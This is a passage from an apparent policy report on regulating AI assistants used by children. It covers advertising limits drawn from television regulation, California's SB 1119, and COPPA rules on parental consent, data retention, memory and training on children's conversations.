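An assistant that withholds answers may teach children more per question, but they may also stop using it. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase one Tennessee student's message to Khanmigo as "just give me it I already got it wrong". Estonia gave its upper secondary students a learning app. Hallitschke and colleagues report that students commonly complained about how many questions it asked and continued to use other platforms more often than the app.

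There is good reason for the rule not to require hints. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read alone first. The students with immediate access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. They were adults preparing for a test and were paid for good scores, so a 12-year-old with a worksheet might behave differently, but the result suggests that the stricter design does not always teach more. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most promising results when AI help was part of the practice routine instead of something students had to seek out.

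A standard based on results leaves that choice to the developer. Because the average result includes the children who gave up, a tutor that irritates most of its users will fail even if it teaches the rest well. But a trial can't reproduce every temptation. At home, a pupil who finds the approved tutor tiresome can open a general chatbot in another tab, so the label will be most useful in classrooms, where a teacher can see the screen.

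## Restricting advertising and selling

An AI tutor with an educational label could still recommend a brand of calculator because the manufacturer pays for the mention. Television regulators have dealt with paid messages to children since the 1970s, and each of their restrictions targeted a particular way of selling. The restriction on who does the selling applies very well to conversations with an AI, but limits on the amount of advertising are a poor fit.

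### The cap on advertising minutes

In the early 1970s the broadcasters' own code allowed up to 16 minutes of commercials an hour on Saturday mornings, far more than in the evening, when adults were watching. The industry lowered the limit under pressure from parents and the FCC, but the limits lapsed in the early 1980s. The 1990 Act restored limits, at 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays, and applied them to cable channels too. The FCC extended them to satellite, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Children's Television Act* (2011).

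Broadcasters seem to have kept to the caps most of the time. Stations have to certify their compliance when they renew their licenses, and over two rounds of renewals they reported about 7,000 violations of the advertising and record-keeping rules, mostly for running too many minutes. They paid almost $3 million in fines, or roughly $430 per violation. These were the stations' own reports, but anyone with a stopwatch could have checked them. (The FCC caught only seven violations on cable and satellite, which it barely monitored.)

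Even a limit on advertising minutes required the FCC to define what counted as advertising. In 2004 it counted more of the trailers that stations run for their upcoming programs as commercial time, and two years later it shortened the list of trailers that counted.

A chat has no obvious unit for measuring how much of it is advertising. An assistant that puts one sponsored suggestion in every 20 replies would be at 5 percent, well under television's weekend cap of 17.5 percent of each hour. But the suggestion comes from the same assistant that has just explained fractions to the child, and that may have information that the child has birthday money to spend. Counting words instead of replies would let a company reduce advertising's share by making the other replies longer. An hourly allowance would be worse, because the company would be allowed more advertising the longer it kept the child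 talking.

A fixed daily cap could work for advertisements displayed beside the chat, but the assistant's own replies should contain no advertising.

### Separating the program from the seller

The FCC's 1974 policy required a clear break between program and commercial, which stations usually supplied with a few seconds of "we'll be right back after these messages". Such a break can only help a child who already knows what a commercial is. The psychologists Edward Palmer and Cynthia McDowell tested the separators then in use and reported in 1979 that they did not help kindergartners and first-graders recognize commercials.

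Host-selling was a more powerful technique. On *Romper Room*, a show set in a make-believe kindergarten, the teacher played with the program's line of toys and recommended them to the children at home. Action for Children's Television made the show one of its first targets. The FCC's ban on host-selling covers only a character's own program, so Fred Flintstone can advertise cereal to children during other programs.

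There is little evidence on how well stations obeyed the host-selling ban. Most of the violations that GAO counted concerned time limits, which suggests either that stations obeyed the ban or that they were better at noticing overruns than host-selling.

An AI assistant is like a children's television host who is always available. It has the child's trust and answers her by name, and an advertiser could pay it to bring up a product when she mentions wanting one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of the state's chatbot bill, compares this to finding out that your best friend was paid to suggest a restaurant. The comparison is a good one, except that a six-year-old probably wouldn't see the problem, whereas an adult would be angry at the friend.

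The television rule against host-selling needs one change to work for AI assistants. It allows a character to advertise during other programs, but an assistant has no separate programs. A companion character may appear in an app, notifications, emails and a toy, so the ban has to cover everything the character says, wherever it appears.

The separation rule would then apply to whatever advertising remains. On a screen, a company can put an advertisement in a box outside the conversation, in a different typeface and color. A talking bear has no separate space for one. It could play a jingle and switch voices to mark an advertisement, but the 1979 result gives little reason to expect a four-year-old to understand what that means, so voice products for young children should carry no advertising.

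### Programs that are advertisements

In 1969 ABC began showing *Hot Wheels*, a cartoon about young racing drivers that shared its name with Mattel's toy cars. Topper, a rival toy maker, complained to the FCC that the show was a half-hour commercial. The FCC largely agreed and told stations to log part of each episode as advertising time, and ABC dropped the show in 1971. When the FCC abandoned this policy and the time limits in 1984, cartoons based on toys, such as *Transformers* and *G.I. Joe*, filled the schedules.

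Congress told the FCC to reconsider program-length commercials, and in 1991 the agency adopted a narrow definition. A cartoon based on a toy is legal, and it counts as a program-length commercial only if a station advertises the toy during the show. A single 30-second spot can turn a half-hour cartoon into 30 minutes of commercial time, when the weekend limit is 5.25 minutes per half hour. Advocates wanted a broader definition, but it would have been hard to write one that covered *Transformers* but not *Sesame Street*, which also has many dolls based on its characters.

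The rule's biggest case also involved Hot Wheels. In November and December 2018, a commercial for a Hot Wheels toy garage ran 11 times during eight episodes of *Team Hot Wheels*, which the broadcaster Sinclair supplied to its own stations and to others. Sinclair had noted that the commercial should not run during the show. But it had changed how it passed on such restrictions, and this one never reached the department that schedules commercials, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024).

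The FCC's *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* (2022) rejected the excuse that the mistake was inadvertent. It also rejected the excuse of stations that said they could not change the commercials because Sinclair had supplied the program with them already in it. The FCC replied that a station cannot delegate its responsibility for what it airs.

In 2024 the agency confirmed fines of $3,334,000 against 19 station groups. Sinclair's share was $2,652,000 for 83 stations, or $4,000 for each episode on each station. Brendan Carr, who had voted for the 2022 notice, dissented from the fine because he objected to treating each airing as a separate violation (Communications Daily, 2025). He became chairman the next year. The FCC's *Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License and Pending Matters* (2025) then settled Sinclair's case, together with some unrelated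 violations, for $500,000, or at most about $750 for each episode on each station, and renewed its licenses.

The rule worked in that the stations knew it, reported their own violations and promised to do better. But the settlement came almost seven years after the commercial aired, when a child who had seen it at six would have been about 13.

The FCC's refusal to let stations blame their supplier is worth copying. A small company that builds a children's app on someone else's language model may also get its advertising from an outside network. If the network sends a child an advertisement it shouldn't, the company should be held responsible, whatever their contract says about reimbursement.

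The definition is harder to carry over. If a toy company offered a chatbot version of its cartoon race-car driver, the character would, by analogy with the 1991 definition, be legal until it advertised the cars. But children would ask it which car is fastest, and any honest answer would name a product. A strict reading would make every such chat an advertisement, while a loose one would let the character discuss the catalog for an hour a day. The rule should probably prohibit urging, so that the character could say which car is fastest if a child asked but could not bring up new models, mention prices or suggest asking Grandma for one.

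### Web addresses and links

By the early 2000s a program could stay within its advertising cap and still display the address of a website that promoted toys. The FCC responded in 2004 with a four-part test for addresses shown outside commercial time. The cable version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commercial limits in children's programs* (2014), requires that the site offer substantial noncommercial content, that it not exist mainly to sell or advertise, that its main pages clearly mark off the commercial parts, and that the page the address leads to not sell or advertise anything. After broadcasters and children's advocates negotiated a joint proposal in 2006, the FCC kept the test nearly intact but relaxed the related limits on host-selling online, exempting some sites run by other companies.

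The condition about the landing page is the most useful for assistants, because an assistant can put a link in any reply and software can check whether the linked page has a shopping cart. A rule could bar links to pages that sell things unless the child has asked where to buy something. The condition about a site's main purpose would be harder to apply, because someone would have to assess the whole site, and an assistant may link to thousands of sites.

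### The FTC's attempt at a ban

All of these restrictions allow companies to advertise to children. In 1977 Action for Children's Television and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a nutrition group, petitioned the FTC about commercials for sugary food. The next year the agency's staff proposed their ban on television advertising to audiences that included many children under eight. For older children, the staff wanted to ban advertisements for the sugary foods that were worst for teeth and to make the advertisers of other sugary foods pay for nutritional messages.

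Cereal, candy, toy and broadcasting companies lobbied Congress to stop the rule. A *Washington Post* editorial accused the FTC of becoming a national nanny, which hurt the agency more than the lobbying because the paper was not an obvious opponent of consumer protection. In the spring of 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly closed. The law that settled the dispute barred the FTC from using the unfairness of advertising to children as the basis for this rule or a substantially similar one. The FTC could still make rules against deceptive advertising and sue individual companies.

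In 1981 the staff recommended dropping the proposed ban. They still believed that children aged six and under trusted commercials and could not evaluate them, and that only a ban would help. But they had concluded that a ban was impractical because young children mostly watched programs with older audiences. Banning advertisements from every program that some five-year-olds watched would have removed advertising from much of television.

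This practical obstacle is much smaller for AI assistants. A television commercial reaches everyone watching the channel, but a chatbot company can show advertising to some users and not others. It still has to estimate which users are children, and it will miss some. Because an adult loses nothing by not seeing advertising, the company can err toward withholding it.

The 1980 law is still in force, so the FTC probably could not issue a general rule declaring chatbot advertising to children unfair, since a court might well find the proceeding substantially similar to the old one. A federal ban would need an act of Congress. The 1980 law does not restrict the states.

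### Bans in Quebec, Sweden and the United Kingdom

Quebec bans commercial advertising directed at children under 13 in any medium, with exceptions such as store windows and packaging. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, regulators and courts consider the nature and purpose of the product, the way the advertisement presents it, and the time and place it appears. All three factors would count against a toy commercial that features a cartoon dragon and airs on a Saturday morning. Under the law, appearing in a program for all ages does not create a presumption that an advertisement is not directed at children. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban in 1989, by three votes to two, relying on young children's vulnerability to advertising.

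Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis estimated the effect of Quebec's ban in *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (2011), using household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992. French-speaking families in Quebec mostly watched local television, so the ban changed what their children saw. English-speaking families there watched a lot of American and Ontario television, and households without children should not have been affected. By comparing these groups with each other and with their counterparts in Ontario, Dhar and Baylis found that the ban reduced the likelihood of buying fast food in a given week by 13 percent. They estimated that it reduced fast-food spending by about US$88 million a year.

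This is better evidence than exists for most restrictions on television advertising, but it holds only if French-speaking parents did not lose interest in fast food for some other reason at the same time. It also covers only fast food.

Sweden has banned television advertising aimed at children under 12 since 1991, but some of its most popular commercial channels broadcast by satellite from the United Kingdom. In 1997 the European Court of Justice considered commercials for a children's dinosaur magazine on one of these channels. It ruled that Sweden could not apply its ban to broadcasts from another member state, because European law made the broadcaster's home country responsible. The ban therefore applied mainly to broadcasters based in Sweden, even though Swedish children could easily watch foreign channels.

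An assistant's maker usually knows roughly where each user is, so it can apply Quebec's law in Quebec without changing anything in Ontario. Spillover like Sweden's should matter less as long as the law depends on the child's location, not the company's. The law may still be hard to enforce against a small foreign company.

Quebec's three-part test would also need some revision. The first two parts apply easily to a sponsored suggestion, but the third assumes a schedule or a place, and a general chatbot has no time slot or place set aside for children. A drafter could replace the third part with signs that a child is in the conversation, such as a stated grade or a request for a bedtime story.

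Since January 2026 the United Kingdom has banned paid online advertising of less healthy food and drink and kept such advertising off television until 9 p.m. These rules apply to everybody, so regulators don't have to determine who is watching. They cover products that fall into one of 13 categories, such as sugary drinks, breakfast cereals and pizza, and score badly on a nutritional test. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt. So are advertisements that promote a brand without showing an identifiable product, so a burger chain can still advertise its name.

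It is too early to know whether the ban has changed what children eat, but two of its features suit AI assistants. Because it covers a type of product and applies to all users, nobody has to work out who is a child. The online ban also falls on whoever pays for the advertisement. If a soda company paid to have its drink recommended in a chatbot's replies, an investigator could look for the payment instead of reading millions of conversations. The ban's weakness is that it exempts brand advertising, so it might not cover a party-planning assistant that is sponsored by a burger chain but never names a burger.

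### Letting the industry regulate itself

American broadcasters limited children's advertising through their own code for years before Congress did. The code ended in 1982, after the Justice Department sued over its advertising standards and a court found that one violated antitrust law. Rivals who agree to sell less advertising are restricting supply, however good their reasons. AI companies that agreed among themselves to keep advertising away from children could face the same objection, which is one reason to set the limit by law.

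Self-regulation that concentrates on content has lasted longer. The advertising industry set up the Children's Advertising Review Unit in 1974 to review advertisements aimed at children and ask companies to change the ones that break its guidelines. In 2006, large food companies began making their own pledges about advertising to children. Dale Kunkel found that foods in the poorest nutritional category made up 84 percent of food advertisements in children's programs in 2005 and about 73 percent in 2009. The pledges may have helped somewhat, but most of the food advertisements were still for food that nutritionists would tell children to avoid.

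The review unit has now convened a working group on AI and helped to publish a list of risks, including hidden advertising, deceptive endorsements and "over-commercialization", with measures that companies could take against them. Engle (2025), in *From Protecting Kids Online to Regulating AI Companions*, acknowledges that the list was not written specifically for chatbots. The paper comes from the organization that runs the review unit, and it offers no evidence yet that any company has changed a product because of the list. Such a list is useful to companies that want to behave well and to legislators looking for a first draft of a law.

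OpenAI has voluntarily gone further. When it announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it said that the advertisements would appear separately from the answers, and that users who said they were under 18, or whom its system classified as minors, would not see any. This is evidence that a large chatbot company can afford not to advertise to children, but the promise concerns a test and the company can revise it.

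### What California enacted

California's 2026 chatbot law, SB 1119, began with something close to a ban on advertising in chats. The version that legislators considered in April would have required companies to stop their chatbots from advertising products during a conversation with a child. That requirement was still in the bill on July 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), another staff analysis. The law that the governor signed on September 10 is looser. In the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an operator may show a child advertising during a session on certain conditions:

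- It must label the advertisement clearly and conspicuously.
- The advertisement must be age-appropriate.
- The operator may choose it using the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services that the child has expressed during the session.
- It may not use that information to build a profile of the child.

The operator may not otherwise target advertising with personal information from a chat, or show advertising based on what the child does on other companies' sites and apps. Nor may it sell the personal information it gathers from a child through the chatbot. These provisions take effect in July 2027, and they protect everyone under 18. (COPPA separately requires a parent's consent before a company discloses a younger child's data to most advertisers.)

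The exception for expressed interests is wide. A 13-year-old who says she feels ugly has not expressed an interest in goods. If she adds that she wishes there were a cream for it, she arguably has, and the operator may show her a labeled advertisement for one. A court would have to decide whether that advertisement is "age-appropriate."

The law also has no ban on host-selling. It requires reasonable measures against conversational advertising that breaks the conditions above, which implies that advertising that meets them is allowed. These conditions don't require the advertisement to come from someone other than the assistant. A cartoon companion that says "Sponsored!" and then praises a brand of sneakers in its usual voice may well be legal in California, although the FCC has for decades forbidden a cartoon character to do the equivalent during its own show.

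Another exception sensibly covers recommendations that a user explicitly requests, since a teenager should be able to ask which bicycle helmet to buy. But it doesn't distinguish an honest answer from a paid one. The duty to label "any advertising displayed to a child user" has no such exception, so a paid answer would probably still need a label. Drafters elsewhere should state explicitly that paid answers need one.

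### Labels or bans

ITIF makes the main case for relying on labels. The FTC already expects influencers to disclose when a brand is paying them, and search engines to set paid results apart with borders or shading and words such as "ad". ITIF would hold chatbots to the same standard. It opposes banning even targeted advertising, because advertising pays for free services and poorer families would lose most if those disappeared. It adds that companies generally sell advertisers access to a type of user without handing over the user's data.

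Two federal bills take the opposite approach. The CHATBOT Act would ban targeted advertising on chatbots, and Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising altogether. According to Markey's bill, a company can weave advertisements into replies or steer users toward products through the way it trains the model. Steering through training is a serious problem for labels. If a model has learned to slightly favor one brand of sneakers, no single reply contains an advertisement to label.

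ITIF also undercuts its own proposal by arguing, in the same report, against warning labels on chatbots because most users ignore them and children don't always understand them. A label on a particular advertisement is probably more informative to a 16-year-old than a general warning. But it helps only children who can read it and who understand that advertisers want to persuade them, which rules out most children under seven or eight.

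The argument that an advertising ban would cut off funding is weaker for assistants than it was for television. Saturday cartoons had no other audience to pay for them. General chatbots earn money from adults and businesses, and children are a small share of their users. Talking toys and tutors are usually paid products. Free companion apps with a mostly young audience would lose revenue under a ban, and some might close, but these are the products in which advertising through an AI friend would do the most harm.

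American courts would accept labels more readily than bans. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains, a state may ban misleading advertising outright and may generally require advertisers to disclose plain facts. To restrict truthful advertising, it needs a substantial interest and a carefully designed limit. The committee's staff thought the earlier, stricter version of SB 1119 met that test. A state could also defend a ban on host-selling by arguing that a paid recommendation in a friend's voice misleads a young child even if every word is true. That argument gets weaker as the child gets older and would be hard to win for 17-year-olds.

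### Purchases and prompts to keep talking

Television could only urge a child to buy something, but an app can also take the payment. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps. One cause was that after a parent typed a password, the child could keep buying for 15 minutes without entering it again. The FTC could bring the case because Congress had left it free to act against individual companies.

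California's law prohibits only one kind of sales pitch in a chat, requests for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A companion therefore may not tell a child that it will forget her unless she pays, but it apparently may tell her that it would look great in a new hat that costs $4.99. A simpler rule would require a parent to approve each purchase when it happens and forbid the assistant to raise the subject of buying.

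Prompts to keep talking are also a sales technique if the company earns money from the time children spend. ITIF describes rewards for logging in daily and companions that become "sad" when a user stays away. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards at unpredictable intervals that are meant to increase use, while ITIF would rather let parents switch such features off. California requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or telling a child to come back often, and requires push notifications to be off by default. A company that doesn't advertise to children has less reason to use these techniques, so limiting advertising also makes the design rules easier to enforce.

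### An example clause

A drafter who wants to combine the parts that carry over could write:

1. A company may not accept payment, including a commission on sales, for anything its assistant says to a user under 18.
2. The assistant may answer a child's question about a product. It may not otherwise suggest that the child buy something, including an upgrade to the assistant itself, in conversation or in a notification.
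3. Advertising to users aged 13 to 17 must appear outside the conversation, with a label, and the company may not choose it using anything the user has said. Users under 13 see no advertising.
4. The assistant may link to a page that sells something only if the child has asked where to buy it.
5. A parent must approve each purchase by a child under 13 at the time of the purchase.
6. The company that offers the assistant is responsible for advertisements that its suppliers insert.

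If a 12-year-old asks a general chatbot which headphones she can get for $40, this clause lets it compare three models and, if she asks, tell her where they are on sale. The company can't earn a commission if she buys a pair, and the chatbot can't bring up a better pair for $60 the following week. In California, the company could take the commission as long as it labeled the recommendation.

The first item also covers Markey's case of a model trained to prefer a brand, if someone paid for the preference. It doesn't cover a company that trains its assistant to favor its own products, since nobody pays for that preference. The second item covers suggestions the assistant volunteers, but not slanted answers to questions. To detect those, a tester would have to ask the same question about headphones many times and count how often the assistant ranked the company's own brand first.

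## Setting privacy rules and asking parents for consent

A company that shows children no advertising still has reasons to keep what they tell its assistant. Recordings of children improve its speech recognition, engineers can find the assistant's mistakes in old conversations, and a child will probably use an assistant more if it remembers her. COPPA lets a company do most of this if a parent agrees. When Congress wrote the law in 1998, websites usually collected a child's data through a form, which a parent could look at before deciding. A parent asked to consent to an assistant has to decide before knowing what the child will tell it.

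### The consent procedure for one child

If an eight-year-old wants to use a voice assistant made for children and gives the app her mother's email address, the company may use the address only to ask for consent. It must delete the address if her mother doesn't answer within a reasonable time.

The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the government's online copy of the current rule, lists what the message must contain. The company must tell the mother what it wants to collect from her daughter, how it will use the information, and which third parties, or what kinds, will receive it and why. It must also tell her that she can allow the collection but refuse the disclosures, except any that are integral to the service. The message must link to a longer notice that includes the company's policy on how long it keeps data.

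The mother then has to show that she is the parent. The rule accepts any method reasonably designed to establish this and lists several:

| Method | What the parent does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form | Signs it and returns it by mail, fax or scan | Slow |
| Phone or video call | Talks to trained staff | Expensive for a small company |
| Government ID | Lets the company check it against a database | Parents must trust a children's app with their ID |
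| Photo ID and selfie | Sends both, and trained staff confirm the match | The same, plus a picture of the parent's face |
| Knowledge questions | Answers multiple-choice questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the household | Some real parents will fail |
| Card or online payment | Uses an account whose owner hears about each transaction | Some children can use a parent's card |
| Email or text | Replies, then gets a second message or a call | A child can pose as the parent |

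The methods that are easiest for parents also tend to be the easiest for children to fake. There is little public evidence on how many parents give up partway. An industry program that certifies companies under COPPA told the FTC that when a service offers the card method, parents use it up to 11 percent of the time if they know the charge will be refunded (FTC, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2025). The figure doesn't show how many of the other parents chose a different method and how many abandoned the app. The FTC has since dropped the requirement to charge the card, expecting more parents to use this method.

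Companies may use the email and text methods only if they don't disclose children's data. This matters to small companies that send each conversation to a larger company's language model. If the larger company only produces the reply, it probably counts as supporting the service's internal operations, so sending it the conversation is not a disclosure. If it also uses the conversations to train its own models, it becomes a third party, and the small company needs a stricter method and a separate consent. Small companies therefore have good reason to sign contracts that forbid suppliers from reusing children's conversations.

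After consenting, the mother can at any time see what the company has collected, refuse further collection, or have the data deleted. The company must verify that she is the parent without making the process too burdensome. It may also end her daughter's service if she refuses further collection or asks for deletion, which gives her a reason not to do either.

Other duties apply whatever the mother decides. The company needs a written security program, an employee in charge of it and a risk assessment at least once a year. Before it shares the data with suppliers, it must get written assurances that they will protect it. It may keep the data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose of collecting it. It also may not require more information for an activity than the activity reasonably needs, and the FTC treats this as a prohibition that a parent's consent can't waive.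 For example, a storytelling assistant may not insist on knowing the name of a child's school, even if her mother has agreed to everything. These duties are probably the most useful part of COPPA, because they also protect children whose parents approve every request without reading it.

### Voice clips and schools

COPPA has several exceptions to the consent requirement, most of them narrow. For example, a company may use a child's email address once to answer her question if it then deletes the address.

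The exception for voice clips matters most for assistants. The FTC adopted it as an enforcement policy in 2017 and wrote it into the rule in 2025. A company may record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to respond to her specific request, collects no other personal information, doesn't share the recording and deletes it immediately afterward. A company therefore doesn't need a parent's permission if its smart speaker answers "how many legs does a spider have?" and deletes the clip, but it does if the speaker attaches the question to a profile with the child's name. One certification program, kidSAFE, asked the FTC to extend the exception to photographs, so that a child could turn her picture into a cartoon. The FTC declined because it had too little evidence.

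The exception gives companies a reason to leave out accounts and memory. But it works badly for long conversations, in which an eight-year-old is likely to mention her name, street or teacher without being asked.

The rules for schools are less settled. Under FTC guidance, a school may consent on parents' behalf when a company collects data for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding a version of this to its children's privacy rule. It dropped the proposal the next year because the Education Department was planning to amend its student records rules, which might have conflicted with the change. The guidance still applies, so a school can consent to a math tutoring app keeping pupils' answers to choose their next problems, but not to the company using those answers to build a product for other customers.

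### What changed in 2025

Companies have had to comply with most of the FTC's 2025 amendments since April 2026. The most important one for AI assistants requires separate parental consent for disclosing a child's data to third parties. Parents could already refuse such disclosures, but now a company may not make them unless the parent has agreed through a distinct, affirmative act. A company can ask during sign-up or later, when a child reaches a feature that shares data. It may not withhold the service from a child whose parent refuses.

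Companies can skip separate consent only for disclosures that are integral to the service. The FTC defined this fairly strictly, as disclosures necessary to provide the product the customer asked for. It expressly excluded disclosures for money, for advertising, and to train or develop AI. Some companies objected that another request would tire parents, who would then stop reading. In response, the FTC let companies choose when and how to ask, as long as they don't mislead or pressure anyone.

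The rule now counts voiceprints as personal information, so it also protects the mathematical template a toy uses to recognize a child's voice, even if the company has deleted the recording.

The rule bans companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires them to publish a written policy explaining why they need the data and when they will delete it. Shortly before he became the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson pointed out that the rule doesn't define "indefinitely". McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, a law firm's commentary, notes that a company could set an excessively long period and still technically comply. A drafter could prevent this by setting a maximum number of days for each kind of record.

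The FTC proposed a rule that went beyond privacy, then dropped it. The rule would have stopped companies from using children's contact details, collected without full parental consent, to prompt those children to use a service more. Industry groups and the American Civil Liberties Union objected, partly because the statute lets a company respond more than once to a child's request. The FTC remained worried about push notifications but accepted that the proposal might conflict with the statute. Rules on how AI assistants hold children's attention probably need a separate law.

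### Using children's data to train AI

The FTC's 2025 statement about AI training covers disclosures to other companies. It doesn't settle whether a company may train its own models on its young users' conversations. Such a company would need ordinary parental consent, and its notice would have to mention training as a use. It could then argue that it needs to keep the conversations for as long as training continues, since the retention limit depends on the purposes the company states.

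FTC officials have taken a harder line in public. When the agency announced its case against Amazon in 2023, Samuel Levine, who then ran its consumer protection bureau, said that "COPPA does not allow companies to keep children's data forever for any reason", least of all to train algorithms. But a press release doesn't bind a court, and Levine was talking about data kept forever. A drafter who wants to prohibit training on children's conversations should say so in the rule.

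### The Alexa case

Amazon's Alexa answers spoken requests through speakers in people's homes. When it detects its wake word, it saves what follows as an audio recording and a text transcript. By 2023 more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which were linked to their parents' profiles and contained the children's names, birth dates and genders.

The government's complaint, which the Justice Department filed for the FTC, alleged three violations of COPPA. According to the FTC's business guidance on the case, Amazon had programmed Alexa to keep children's recordings forever unless a parent intervened. When parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it removed files from some databases but kept transcripts in others, still tied to the child's account. And because Amazon did not do what it had told parents it would, its notices to them were incomplete and untruthful.

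Amazon had said that it kept the recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review them, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. In announcing the case, the FTC noted that the recordings were valuable for that last purpose because children's speech differs from adults'. The agency also alleged that for at least a year Amazon had let 30,000 employees open users' recordings, although many had no need to. In early 2018, Amazon discovered a related fault in how it deleted location data, which by the FTC's account it didn't fully fix until early 2022.

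Amazon denied breaking the law. It said that it required verifiable parental consent before turning on the children's service, that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launch, and that parents could choose how long it kept recordings, or whether it kept them at all.

Amazon settled for $25 million. The court order that the Department of Justice obtained requires the company to find and delete inactive child profiles. Once a customer has asked Amazon to delete voice recordings or location data, the order also forbids the company to use them to create or improve any "data product", including AI models. The FTC's account of the order includes no duty to destroy models already trained on the recordings.

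The FTC had gone further in 2022, when it settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' consent. WW had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Destroying a large language model would cost a company far more, so regulators may hesitate to demand it, particularly if children's conversations were a tiny part of the training data. It would be easier to keep those conversations out of the training data from the start.

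The FTC's 2025 case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable toy robots for ages 6 to 14, shows how a small company can break the rule through its suppliers. Apitor's Android app made users turn on location sharing before they could control the robot. The app included another company's software for sending notifications. According to the complaint, this software collected children's precise locations and let its developer use them for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor hadn't told parents or asked for their consent. It agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company couldn't pay, and it must now make sure any outside software it uses complies with COPPA. A toy maker that adds a chatbot will typically be in the same position, but its supplier will receive children's words as well as their locations.

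### What a 20-minute conversation leaves behind

Suppose the eight-year-old's mother has agreed to everything and the assistant remembers what her daughter says. The girl talks to it for 20 minutes about a story she is writing, and mentions that her dog died, that her parents argued last night and that she feels sick before gym class. If she does half the talking at 100 words a minute, the company now has about 1,000 of her words, which it may store in five forms.

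| Record | What it contains | What COPPA requires | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Her voice | Deletion once it has served the stated purpose | Delete it as soon as software has turned it into text |
| Transcript | Her words and the replies, tied to her account | Access and deletion for her mother | Delete it after 30 days unless the family saves it |
| Memory | Notes such as "dog died" and "dislikes gym" | The same, as far as the notes count as information collected from her | Let her mother see and remove each note |
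| Safety log | The remark about feeling sick, if software flagged it | Consent, because the child-safety exception covers only names and contact details | Keep it for a fixed period where few employees can open it |
| Training data | A copy of the audio or transcript | Notice of the use, and separate consent if the company discloses the data to another company for training | Don't create it |

The Alexa case involved the first two rows, since deleting the audio did not delete the text. An assistant with a memory adds a third copy, which is shorter and more revealing. A rule should therefore require that when a parent deletes a conversation, the company also delete every note and log it made from it, except any safety record the law requires it to keep.

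The definition of personal information also fits an assistant's memory imperfectly. It includes information about the child or her parents that a company "collects online from the child" and combines with an identifier such as a name. A note that her parents argued clearly qualifies, because she told the assistant about it. If the assistant concludes that she is an anxious child, the company could argue that it inferred this rather than collecting it from her. Such inferences may be wrong and could affect how the assistant treats her for years, so the definition should explicitly include them.

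Training is the hardest item in the table to undo. COPPA defines deletion as removing information so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business, which is straightforward for a database. A trained model stores no list of conversations, but researchers have got language models to repeat names and phone numbers from their training text. The rule doesn't specify whether a model that might repeat a child's address still holds it in retrievable form.

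Amazon's reason for wanting recordings is still a fair objection to a ban on training, because speech recognition trained only on adults will understand children poorly. But a company can pay families to record children for that purpose, with a script and an explanation, instead of using what a child says when she thinks she is talking to a friend.

### The 48-hour rule that California dropped

California's chatbot bill, SB 1119, was much stricter as it stood in June 2026. A child's account would have started in an "ephemeral mode", in which the company had 48 hours to permanently delete conversations, logs and anything else the child had entered. Only a parent could have changed this setting, by agreeing to memory. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wanted the bill to also ban training on children's conversations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer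 Protection.

The law the governor signed contains neither the 48-hour limit nor an express training ban. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, instead requires companies to turn off "persistent conversational memory" by default from July 2027, so the assistant may not draw on old conversations in new ones unless a parent with a linked account allows it. The company may still store the old conversations. A parent who reads that memory is off might reasonably assume the conversations have been deleted, but for most children they won't have been.

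The law bans companies from selling the stored conversations and lets them use the data only as needed to provide or maintain a product that the child requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations. This probably rules out using the data to train an unrelated product. But a company could argue that improving the model behind the chatbot is part of maintaining the chatbot, and a court would have to decide.

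The 48-hour rule would have given better protection against hackers, curious employees and future changes in company policy, but it would also have destroyed evidence. The committee's analysis describes a series of lawsuits in which families allege that a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide or self-harm, and several include long excerpts from the conversations. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, and his family's complaint includes his last exchange with ChatGPT. If chatbots had deleted everything after two days, some of these families might never have learned what happened.

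In the most serious cases, by contrast, the final law requires companies to keep data. If a company has alerted a parent that a child is in imminent danger, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of its chatbot, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time.

For children under 13, this may conflict with COPPA, which entitles a parent to have a child's data deleted at any time. The California law doesn't require anything that would violate federal law, so a company would probably delete a 12-year-old's record if a parent asked, but would keep a 13-year-old's. If a 12-year-old tells an assistant that her father hits her, he could ask the company to erase the evidence. Congress or the FTC should let companies keep flagged conversations for a fixed period despite a deletion request, and only investigators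 and courts should have access to them.

Deletion also makes it harder to notice that a child is in trouble. A girl who says once that she skipped lunch may just have been busy, but if she says it every day for three weeks, the software should raise an alarm. California allows for this by not counting information needed for a child's safety as memory. The exemption is reasonable, though a company could use it to justify keeping almost anything. Drafters should limit it to flagged passages and require companies to record every employee who opens one.

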